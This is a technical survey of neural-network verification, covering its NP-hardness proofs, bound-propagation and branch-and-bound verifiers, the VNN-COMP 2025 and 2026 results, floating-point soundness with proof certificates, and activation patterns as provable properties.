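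### Turning a logic problem into a network

One can show that verification is as hard as anything in NP by translating a single NP-complete problem into it, usually 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

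The following construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network and a query:

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A negated variable has the value 1 − x.
2. Each clause with literals l1, l2 and l3 gets the value 1 − ReLU(1 − l1 − l2 − l3). This is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three literals are true.
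3. One output, y, is the sum of the clause values. The query requires y = m, so every clause must be true.
4. Each input also gets an output z = x − ReLU(2x − 1), and the query requires z = 0. For x up to ½, z equals x, which is 0 only at x = 0. For larger x, z equals 1 − x, which is 0 only at x = 1.

For example, in the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)", the first clause has the value 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 1 − 0) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The literals of the second clause are all 0, so its value is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. The table gives the results for this input and three others.

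| a, b, c | a or b or c | not a or not b or c | y | z for each input | Meets the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No, y is not 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No, y is not 2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½, ½, ½ | No, z is not 0 |

Any assignment that makes the formula true satisfies the query. Conversely, any input that satisfies the query consists of 0s and 1s and makes every clause true. The query is therefore satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

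The network is also small. It needs only one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, because x is never negative and a neuron that computes ReLU(x) therefore passes it on unchanged. A polynomial-time verifier would thus give polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. The property that corresponds to the query is "every input between 0 and 1 gives either y ≠ m or some z ≠ 0". It is true exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so proving it means proving the formula unsatisfiable.

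### An error in the original reduction

The last row of the table shows why the condition on z matters. If every input is ½, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause has the value 1. Without this condition, the query would be satisfiable for every formula, including contradictory ones.

This is what went wrong in the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. They used the clause value above, but to keep each input close to 0 or 1 they computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange showed that every x between 0 and 1 passes this check; at x = ½, for example, both terms are 0. They replaced the check with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is the z of the construction above with its sign reversed. With this change the reduction works, so the theorem still holds.

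### How simple a hard network can be

Sälzer and Lange then looked for restrictions that might make the problem easy, and found that several plausible ones do not. One hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness, even if the conditions only limit individual inputs and outputs. To show this, they merge all the outputs into one:

y = Σ [ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − l1 − l2 − l3)

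The left-hand sum runs over the n inputs and the right-hand sum over the m clauses. Each input contributes its distance from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 or 1. Each false clause subtracts 1. The output can therefore equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the two-clause formula, the target is 1.5. The satisfying assignment (1, 0, 0) reaches it, while (1, 1, 0) gives 0.5 and (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

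The problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is restricted to −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d. This includes networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, for which the construction needs eight layers. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) cites a result by Weng and colleagues that even approximating the answer in polynomial time is hard for networks with one output and no limit on depth.

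Sälzer and Lange's constructions all use at least one input per variable in the formula, so formulas with more variables need more inputs. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which limits how many combinations of neuron states can occur.

### Counting the linear regions

A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its incoming sum is zero. This boundary is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. The boundaries cut the input space into regions, and within each region each first-layer neuron stays either on or off.

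Three lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions, although three neurons have eight conceivable combinations of states. In general, n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For three lines this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For one layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs it is

1 + 300 + 44,850 + 4,455,100 + 330,791,175 + 19,582,837,560 = 19,918,128,986,

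or about 2 × 10¹⁰.

Deeper networks can have more regions. In an ACAS Xu network, the 50 hyperplanes of the first layer create at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

regions. Inside any one of them, the sums that enter the next layer are again linear in the five inputs, so the next 50 neurons can cut that region into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The same holds for every later layer, which gives a limit of 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸, for all six layers.

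Both numbers are far smaller than the 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable combinations of neuron states. A solver could in principle enumerate the regions and solve one linear problem in each. At a million problems per second, the single layer would take less than six hours, but the six layers would take about 6 × 10²⁴ years.

These limits can be far above the true count. For the four-neuron example network, the calculation gives 4 × 4 = 16 regions, but only six combinations of states occur. A query about a small box involves only the regions that meet the box. But the calculation gives no reduction for a network with at least as many inputs as neurons. If 300 ReLUs receive the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the sum includes every way of choosing neurons and comes to exactly 2³⁰⁰.

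### Few inputs and narrow layers

For a single hidden layer of n neurons and a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ. Enumerating them therefore takes time polynomial in n, but the exponent rises with every extra input. Doubling the number of neurons in a large layer multiplies the number of regions by about 32 with five inputs and by about a million with 20.

Parameterized complexity studies how running time depends on a quantity such as the number of inputs, d, as well as on the size of the network, n. A problem is in the class XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed d, even if the exponent of n grows with d. It is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponent of n is the same for every d, as in a running time of 2ᵈ·n². A fixed-parameter tractable method could handle large networks as long as they had few inputs.

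*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) rules this out for several basic verification problems and concludes that simple enumeration is "basically best possible" in its dependence on the number of inputs. Such results are conditional, usually on the assumption that parameterized counterparts of NP contain problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable, or that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Efficient verification may still be possible for networks with special structure. The paper mentions input-convex networks, whose architecture makes the output a convex function of the input, and training methods that guarantee efficient verification.

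*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that when depth can grow, verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Four neurons have at most 16 combinations of active and inactive states, so L hidden layers can have up to 16ᴸ.

Their networks simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory, a string of 0s and 1s, in the base-4 digits of a real number, writing 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. The gap between these digits lets ReLUs extract them one at a time. Most numbers between 0 and 1 also contain the digits 0 or 2, so a query about a box of inputs covers many points that don't encode a memory. The network uses one of its four values to flag an input as soon as the simulation reaches an invalid digit, so the query can exclude it.

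The theorem needs networks whose depth grows with the problem. It also needs exact arithmetic, because a single number has to hold a long string of digits. Bournez and colleagues also consider running one width-4 network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, as happens when a network controls a machine. If the number of repetitions has no limit, whether the output ever reaches a given region is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case.

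### Whether the hard cases matter

NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows across a whole family of queries, some of which can still be easy. Even a single network can have both easy and hard queries. For example, in the network built from a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 clauses, deciding whether y can equal 1,000 while every z is 0 requires solving the formula. Deciding whether y can exceed 1,000 is easy, because each clause value is 1 minus a ReLU output, which is never negative. A relaxation that keeps only this fact about each ReLU proves that y never exceeds 1,000 without case splits.

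Trained networks may also be easier to verify than networks that encode logic problems. Networks are not trained to encode 3-SAT formulas, and bound tightening settled about 90% of the ReLUs in many of the ACAS Xu queries. Hard networks might even depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which training would almost never produce. In that case, a little random noise would destroy the coincidences and make verification fast.

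Smoothed analysis of the simplex algorithm is a precedent for this idea. Simplex takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that small random changes to a problem's numbers make the expected running time polynomial. Smoothed analysis lets an adversary choose the problem, adds random noise to it, and averages the running time over the noise only.

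In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) applies smoothed analysis to neural networks by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, then limiting the results to the range from −2 to 2 and rounding them. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, assuming the standard conjecture that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The result holds for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, starting weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

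A single false clause changes the output of a 3-SAT network only slightly, and noise on thousands of weights could hide the change. Soltanalian therefore starts from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment makes every clause true or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard.

With 6,000 clauses, the largest output of Soltanalian's network is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 1,900, so noise would have to shift the output by about 100 to change the answer. Soltanalian's bounds imply an average shift of less than 55 at this noise level. Both the gap and the average shift grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at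 most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for the gap problem.

The hard networks do not depend on exact weights, so a need for exact weights cannot explain why verification might usually be easy. An adversary still built these networks from logic formulas. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and how often they are is an empirical question.

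### Other activations and other questions

If every neuron in a network is linear, a query is a single linear problem, so verification takes polynomial time. For any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, such as leaky ReLU, verification remains in NP, because a certificate can list the piece that each neuron uses.

Smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid involve exponentials, so exact verification leads to problems whose decidability depends on unproven mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues avoid this by allowing a tolerance δ. An algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, it may give either answer. This version is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons per layer and any common smooth activation, including tanh, sigmoid and GELU.

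Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks that round numbers to a limited number of digits, in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic, if the specification can refer to individual bits (cited in Wurm, 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*). PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably larger.

Wurm also classifies questions beyond the basic query, starting from the kind of polynomial-time translation into linear arithmetic that Bollig uses. A theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 then gives an upper limit on a question's complexity based on its pattern of "for all" and "there exists". Checking that two ReLU networks always give the same output is coNP-complete, as is proving an ordinary property. Detecting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, is probably harder. It requires deciding whether there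 is a trigger that works for all inputs. If triggers consist of values from a finite set, this problem is complete for a class one level above NP, and no polynomial number of robustness queries can settle it unless several complexity classes believed to be distinct are equal.

Verification becomes harder still if the weights are uncertain. Suppose a fault can move each weight anywhere within a small range, and the question is whether some combination of weights and inputs leads to a forbidden output. The network then multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so the equations are no longer linear. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs. Researchers generally expect the polynomial problem to be harder than any problem in NP.

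Rules that a program extracts from a trained network are in general no easier to check than other properties. A rule such as "every input in this polyhedron gets class 1" is itself a property, so the coNP-completeness theorem covers it. Under another common kind of rule, monotonicity, raising a certain input never lowers the output. Checking monotonicity is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Wurm attributes to an earlier paper on extracted rules. Checking is easier when a rule's precondition fixes the states of neurons. If the precondition leaves k ReLUs undecided, a solver needs to solve at most 2ᵏ linear problems for each way of violating the postcondition, so one is enough when every ReLU is fixed.

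## What exact verifiers can handle in practice

Despite the worst-case results, verifiers have become much faster on benchmark networks. The best current tools take less than two minutes to settle ACAS Xu queries that took Reluplex hours or days. They quickly calculate guaranteed bounds on each neuron's output and split the query only where those bounds are too loose to settle it.

### The triangle around an undecided neuron

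Let s be the sum that enters a ReLU and z its output, and suppose s stays between l and u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, because z is linear in s throughout the region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the graph of z against s is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises in a straight line to (u, u).

The usual relaxation replaces this bent line with the triangle that has the same three corners:

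z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l)

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the whole graph of a ReLU neuron between its input bounds. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if its large constants are the neuron's own bounds and the "on" variable may take any value between 0 and 1.

For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge is z ≤ 0.5·s + 0.5. At s = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.5. If l is −0.1 instead, it allows values only up to about 0.09. Tighter ranges therefore make some neurons stable and shrink the triangles of the rest.

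### Carrying bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation, the simplest of Marabou's layer-by-layer calculations, finds these ranges with the least computation. To get the lower limit of a sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit. It does not account for neurons sharing inputs, so its ranges are often too wide.

CROWN, a 2018 method that Marabou also uses, works backward and keeps track of the shared inputs. To find a lower bound on a quantity, it replaces each ReLU with a straight line, which lies below the ReLU's graph if the ReLU's weight is positive and above it if the weight is negative. It repeats this until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. The line below an unstable ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the refinement α-CROWN adjusts these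 slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

The four-neuron example network shows the difference when the property to verify is "every input with x1 between 0.2 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 0 gets class 1". Interval bounds alone show that N11 is on and N22 is off, but N12 receives a sum between −0.8 and 1, so it is unstable. The network predicts class 1 if the sum entering N21, 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12, is positive.

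| Method | Lower bound on the sum entering N21 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds | −0.011 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds after splitting on N12 | 0.06 if on, 0.1 if off | Proved |
| Linear bounds after splitting x1 at 0.6 | 0.014 below, 0.157 above | Proved |

The upper edge of N12's triangle is 5/9·(x1 + x2 + 0.8). Substituting it gives a lower bound of about 0.389·x1 − 0.611·x2 − 0.089, which is slightly too low to prove the property at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0. Splitting on N12 removes the triangle. Splitting the range of x1 leaves N12 unstable in both halves but makes its triangles small enough for the proof to succeed.

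### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region. If they don't settle the query, it splits on a neuron or an input, computes new bounds for each part, and repeats the process on any part that remains undecided. In the example, splitting on one of the four neurons was enough.

A split also adds a condition that can tighten the bounds. When N12 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 0, so adding a positive multiple of x1 + x2 to the sum entering N21 cannot increase that sum. The sum is 0.5·(x1 − x2) in this case, and adding 0.5·(x1 + x2) gives x1. Since x1 is at least 0.2, the original sum must also be at least 0.2, rather than 0.1. β-CROWN uses gradient methods to search for such multipliers instead of solving a linear program for every part. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process thousands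 of parts at once.

A verifier that stops after computing bounds runs in polynomial time but is incomplete, meaning that it may answer "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. SuperSimple never splits, so its results give an idea of what splitting adds. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while the three leading tools each proved 139. Over the whole main track, it proved 544 properties, and the winner proved 1,982. This comparison understates what quick bounds can do, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that such bounds can prove.

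### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The VNN-COMP competition measures verifiers' progress on common hardware. An instance is a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools for 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, and one team withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN combines the methods described above. Its developers, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, state in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won every edition from 2021 to 2025.

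It won again in 2026. That year's competition had 13 tools from 11 teams, with 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July. The regular track had 3,373 instances, and average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across benchmarks. The table shows the counts that Ladner and colleagues report for seven of the tools, with percentages out of the 3,373 instances. The errors include missing counterexamples.

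| Place | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | 8% | 955 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It combines known techniques with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

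A success rate of 94% says little about an arbitrary network. The participants choose the benchmarks by vote, tool developers can set parameters for each benchmark, and nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
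|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |

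ACAS Xu shows the progress since 2017 most clearly. The benchmark now has 186 instances, with the first four rules checked on all 45 networks and one instance for each of the other six rules. Reluplex took about ten days on a similar set and left five cases unresolved. In 2026, three tools settled every instance within the 116-second limit, though they ran on a modern GPU.

### What makes an instance hard

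The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and the tools settled nearly all of these instances. Unstable neurons matter more, since each one adds an approximation error and may require a split. The ReluSplitter benchmark tests this by rewriting a network so that more of its neurons are unstable while it still computes the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove or disprove.

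A larger input region makes more neurons unstable and widens the triangles of those that already were. Depth loosens the bounds further, because each layer starts from the errors of the one before. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced some of CROWN's linear bounds inside a network with intervals. This moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 on a four-layer MNIST network and by almost 800 on a six-layer one, where the bounds were still sound but useless.

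Certified training can make verification easier. It includes computed bounds in the training objective to produce a network whose robustness can be proved with those bounds. It often reduces accuracy, and some hard cases remain. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers of VNN-COMP, used it to train six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out.

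The timeout rate varied between networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in every pixel value classified 84% of the images correctly, and 6.6% of its queries timed out. A wider version was slightly more accurate but had more than twice as many timeouts. A network trained for changes of 8/255 timed out on only 1.3% of queries, although the regions to be checked were four times as wide in every dimension. This was partly because it classified only 57% of the images correctly, and a misclassified image is an immediate counterexample. But even among correctly classified images, its timeout rate was about 2.3%, compared with 7.9% for the 2/255 network of the same width, so training can affect the timeout rate more than the size of the region does.

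The competition used 60 instances from this set, chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33, and no other tool settled more than 20.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input, and softmax involves exponentials and a division. These operations aren't piecewise linear, so fixing neuron states can't make the query linear. Verifiers need a separate relaxation for each operation. For instance, if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, linear bounds place p·q between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). At p = q = 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the ranges of p and q reduces this error but never removes it.

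The VNN-COMP transformer benchmark uses small image classifiers for this reason. One network has two layers and the other has three, and each has three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. Both use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

### Convolutional networks

Most current verifiers handle convolutional layers and max pooling directly. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of small patches of an image, using the same weights for every patch, so it is a linear layer with repeated weights. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, is piecewise linear.

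Reluplex was written for fully connected networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends it to convolutional networks by splitting the network in two. The method runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers to get its features, then uses Reluplex on the fully connected layers to look for a counterexample within δ of those features. If Reluplex finds one, the method works backward through the pooling and convolutional layers to construct a matching image.

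They tested this on an MNIST network with 95% accuracy. For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no counterexample at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.3, some features within range led to the label 5, and at δ = 0.5, others led to 8. δ measures changes to the features rather than the pixels, so turning the δ = 0.2 result into a guarantee about images also requires a proof that certain pixel changes never move any feature by more than 0.2.

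Counterexamples have a similar gap, because some combinations of features correspond to no image. Xu and colleagues discard a counterexample if the backward calculation has no solution. Their rule for undoing max pooling can also fail to reproduce the features, because it lowers values that are too high but never raises values that are too low. A reconstructed image therefore counts as a counterexample only if running it through the full network confirms it. Xu and colleagues also retrained the network on some of these images, which raised its accuracy on other images made the same way from 0% to 99.65%, but this isn't evidence of robustness to other kinds of change.

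### The largest networks in 2026

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all of them. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of the 2,400 available points, so it must have settled at least one instance in every regular benchmark, including VGG16. The score doesn't show whether it proved or refuted the VGG16 properties. CIFAR-100 is clearer evidence that robustness to changes in every pixel can be proved, with 127 proofs for networks of a few million parameters.

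Memory is one obstacle to going further, because the weights and the matrices for bound propagation normally have to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to divide them between several, using two techniques from the training of large models:

- Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound matrices. On a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. In deeper networks it relied on the interval bounds that performed so badly on six layers.
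- Fully sharded data parallelism stores the weights in pieces and assembles one layer at a time. The bounds stayed identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Fully sharded data parallelism is the only technique that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested with branch and bound, and it saved little or no memory. During branch and bound, most of the memory holds the adjustable slopes, which α-CROWN needs for every unstable neuron in every part of the search. For an MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of the larger CIFAR-100 network on two GPUs, but the proof needed no splits, and one GPU produced it with slightly less memory. They never used more than two GPUs, so it is still unknown how the techniques behave on a large cluster.

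Frontier language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and about two million times as many as the transformers in VNN-COMP. More memory alone would not make models of this size verifiable, because bounds loosen with depth and attention is hard to relax. A language model also generates one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so a property of a whole answer involves many runs of the network.

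It is also unclear what the precondition would be, as the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The property covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. A proof covers only the second network, not the language model, and applies to every point in the box. Many of those points correspond to no sentence, and an unusual rewording may fall outside the box.

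### How far to trust a proof

Verifiers prove properties over the real numbers but mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so a network that computes ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 outputs 0 for x = 1. Over the real numbers, it is easy to prove that the same network outputs at least 1 for every x between 1 and 2. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but every addition can introduce a small error.

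Rounding errors can lead a solver to report a false property as proved. They can also make the deployed network violate a property that holds over the real numbers. Even two correct programs can disagree about the same network, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Ladner and colleagues specify the exact software and processor type for checking counterexamples, but acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

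The competition also shows that ordinary bugs are common. Agate's 955 errors came largely from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of computing sound bounds, was penalised on two of the image generators, where the leading tools found two more counterexamples than it did. These counts don't separate rounding errors from other faults. They can also miss false proofs, because an "unsatisfiable" answer counts as wrong only if some tool supplies a valid counterexample.

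Two benchmarks check verifiers on instances whose answers are known in advance. One encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas as networks. The other, SoundnessBench, includes properties with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches, so a verifier that reports one of these properties as proved must be faulty.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the errors only make the bounds looser. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but since 2026 they have limited this claim to calculations on the CPU. Alternatively, the solver can use fast, unreliable arithmetic if its result is then checked with exact arithmetic. Marabou's proofs work this way, and Gokavarapu sets out a general version in which every step comes with a certificate made of fractions.

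In the earlier example, suppose N12 is on and the sum entering N21 is not positive. The constraints are then:

- −x1 ≤ −1/5
- x2 ≤ 0
- 3/10·x1 − 7/10·x2 ≤ 0

Multiplying the three inequalities by 3/10, 7/10 and 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −3/50, which is false, so this case is impossible. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel exactly and that the right-hand side is negative. If a solver supplied 0.2999999 instead of 3/10, the variables would not cancel and the checker would reject the certificate, so the solver's output must be converted to exact fractions first. Similar certificates can justify each tightened bound, such as the one showing that N22 is off. Gokavarapu also proves that an impossible case with d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. This limits the size of each certificate but not the number of cases.

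VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "unsatisfiable" answers, though the organisers call this a longer-term goal. A certificate also covers only the constraints given to the checker. If the translation from the network to those constraints is wrong, or the deployed program rounds differently, the certificate can be valid while the program violates the property. A safety margin reduces the risk from rounding. In the example, the smallest sum entering N21 is 0.06, far more than the rounding error of a few 32-bit operations, so the prediction would still hold. For a large network, the margin would have to exceed a proven limit on the combined rounding error of all its layers.

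## Activation patterns as properties to be proved

A verifier needs a property to check. The ACAS Xu rules came from people who knew how a collision-avoidance system should behave, and each robustness property came from a single labelled image. Most other requirements are hard to write down. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues proposed taking preconditions from the network itself. Their method runs the network on many inputs, looks for combinations of neuron states that always accompany a certain output, and uses a decision procedure to check whether each combination guarantees that output.

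### Patterns and signatures

An activation pattern is a list of neurons, each with a required state, on or off. Neurons that aren't on the list may be in either state. An input follows the pattern if it puts every listed neuron into its required state, so a pattern can serve as the precondition of a property. Removing neurons from the list weakens the precondition, so more inputs can meet it. Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for minimal patterns, which stop implying the postcondition if any neuron is removed.

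The activation signature of an input lists the state of every neuron. In the four-neuron example network, the signature of (1, −1) is {N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off}. All inputs with the same signature share one linear formula, so a solver can check a signature without any case splits. A signature does not always determine the class, because the boundary between two classes can run through the region of inputs that share it. Within that region, the postcondition is also a set of linear conditions on the input, so adding it to the signature always gives a valid precondition.

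*NeuralSAT*, one of the leading tools in VNN-COMP, searches a tree of case splits in which every path is a partial activation pattern (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, 2024). An activation pattern in the precondition decides some of these splits before the search begins.

### Input properties are convex

A pattern is closed if, for each neuron it lists, it also lists every neuron that feeds into that neuron, directly or through other layers. The pattern {N11 on, N12 off} is closed, because only the inputs feed into first-layer neurons. The pattern {N21 on} is not closed, because it omits N11 and N12, which feed into N21. A closed pattern that implies the postcondition is called an input property.

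Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs that follow a closed pattern always form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The proof builds on the earlier result that a network is linear once its neuron states are fixed:

1. A closed pattern fixes every neuron that feeds a listed one. For all inputs that follow the pattern, the sum entering each listed neuron is therefore a single formula, W·x + b.
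2. "On" means W·x + b > 0, and "off" means W·x + b ≤ 0.
3. If two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point between them. The region is the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities, so it is convex.

For {N11 on, N12 off}, the two inequalities are x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. As shown earlier, y1 is then 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is positive, and y2 is −y1. So y1 > y2, and the pattern is an input property for class 1.

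The theorem can fail for patterns that are not closed. The inputs (−1, −1) and (7, 3) both turn N21 off, but the point halfway between them, (3, 1), turns it on.

### Layer properties

Input properties are precise but often cover very few inputs. A signature that fixes hundreds of neurons may apply to only one known input and a few near-copies. A layer property is a pattern that lists neurons from only one hidden layer and still implies the postcondition. It can group inputs that look different but produce similar values at that layer.

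In the example network, {N21 on, N22 off} is a layer property for class 1, because y1 = N21 − N22 is positive when the pattern holds. Three of the five inputs in the opening table satisfy it: (1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Only the first two of these also satisfy {N11 on, N12 off}.

Every layer property is a union of input properties, each of which adds one possible combination of states for the neurons that feed the layer. N11 and N12 have four combinations, of which two can occur with {N21 on, N22 off}: N11 on with N12 off, and both on. The layer property therefore covers two convex pieces. In an ACAS Xu network, 200 neurons feed the fifth layer, so a pattern in that layer has 2²⁰⁰ conceivable pieces.

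A pattern from a layer close to the output may only restate the prediction. In the example network, N21 is on exactly when the network predicts class 1, so the pattern {N21 on, N22 off} describes all of class 1 but explains little about it.

### Relaxing one input's signature

The first of two discovery methods starts from one input with the desired output and removes as many neurons as it can from that input's signature:

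1. Use the solver to check whether the full signature implies the postcondition. If it doesn't, stop and return the signature with the postcondition added.
2. Remove all neurons in the last hidden layer from the pattern and check again. Continue towards the input, one layer at a time, until the property fails. The layer that caused the failure is the critical layer, and its neurons go back into the pattern.
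3. Remove the neurons of the critical layer one at a time. Leave a neuron out if the property still holds without it, and otherwise put it back.

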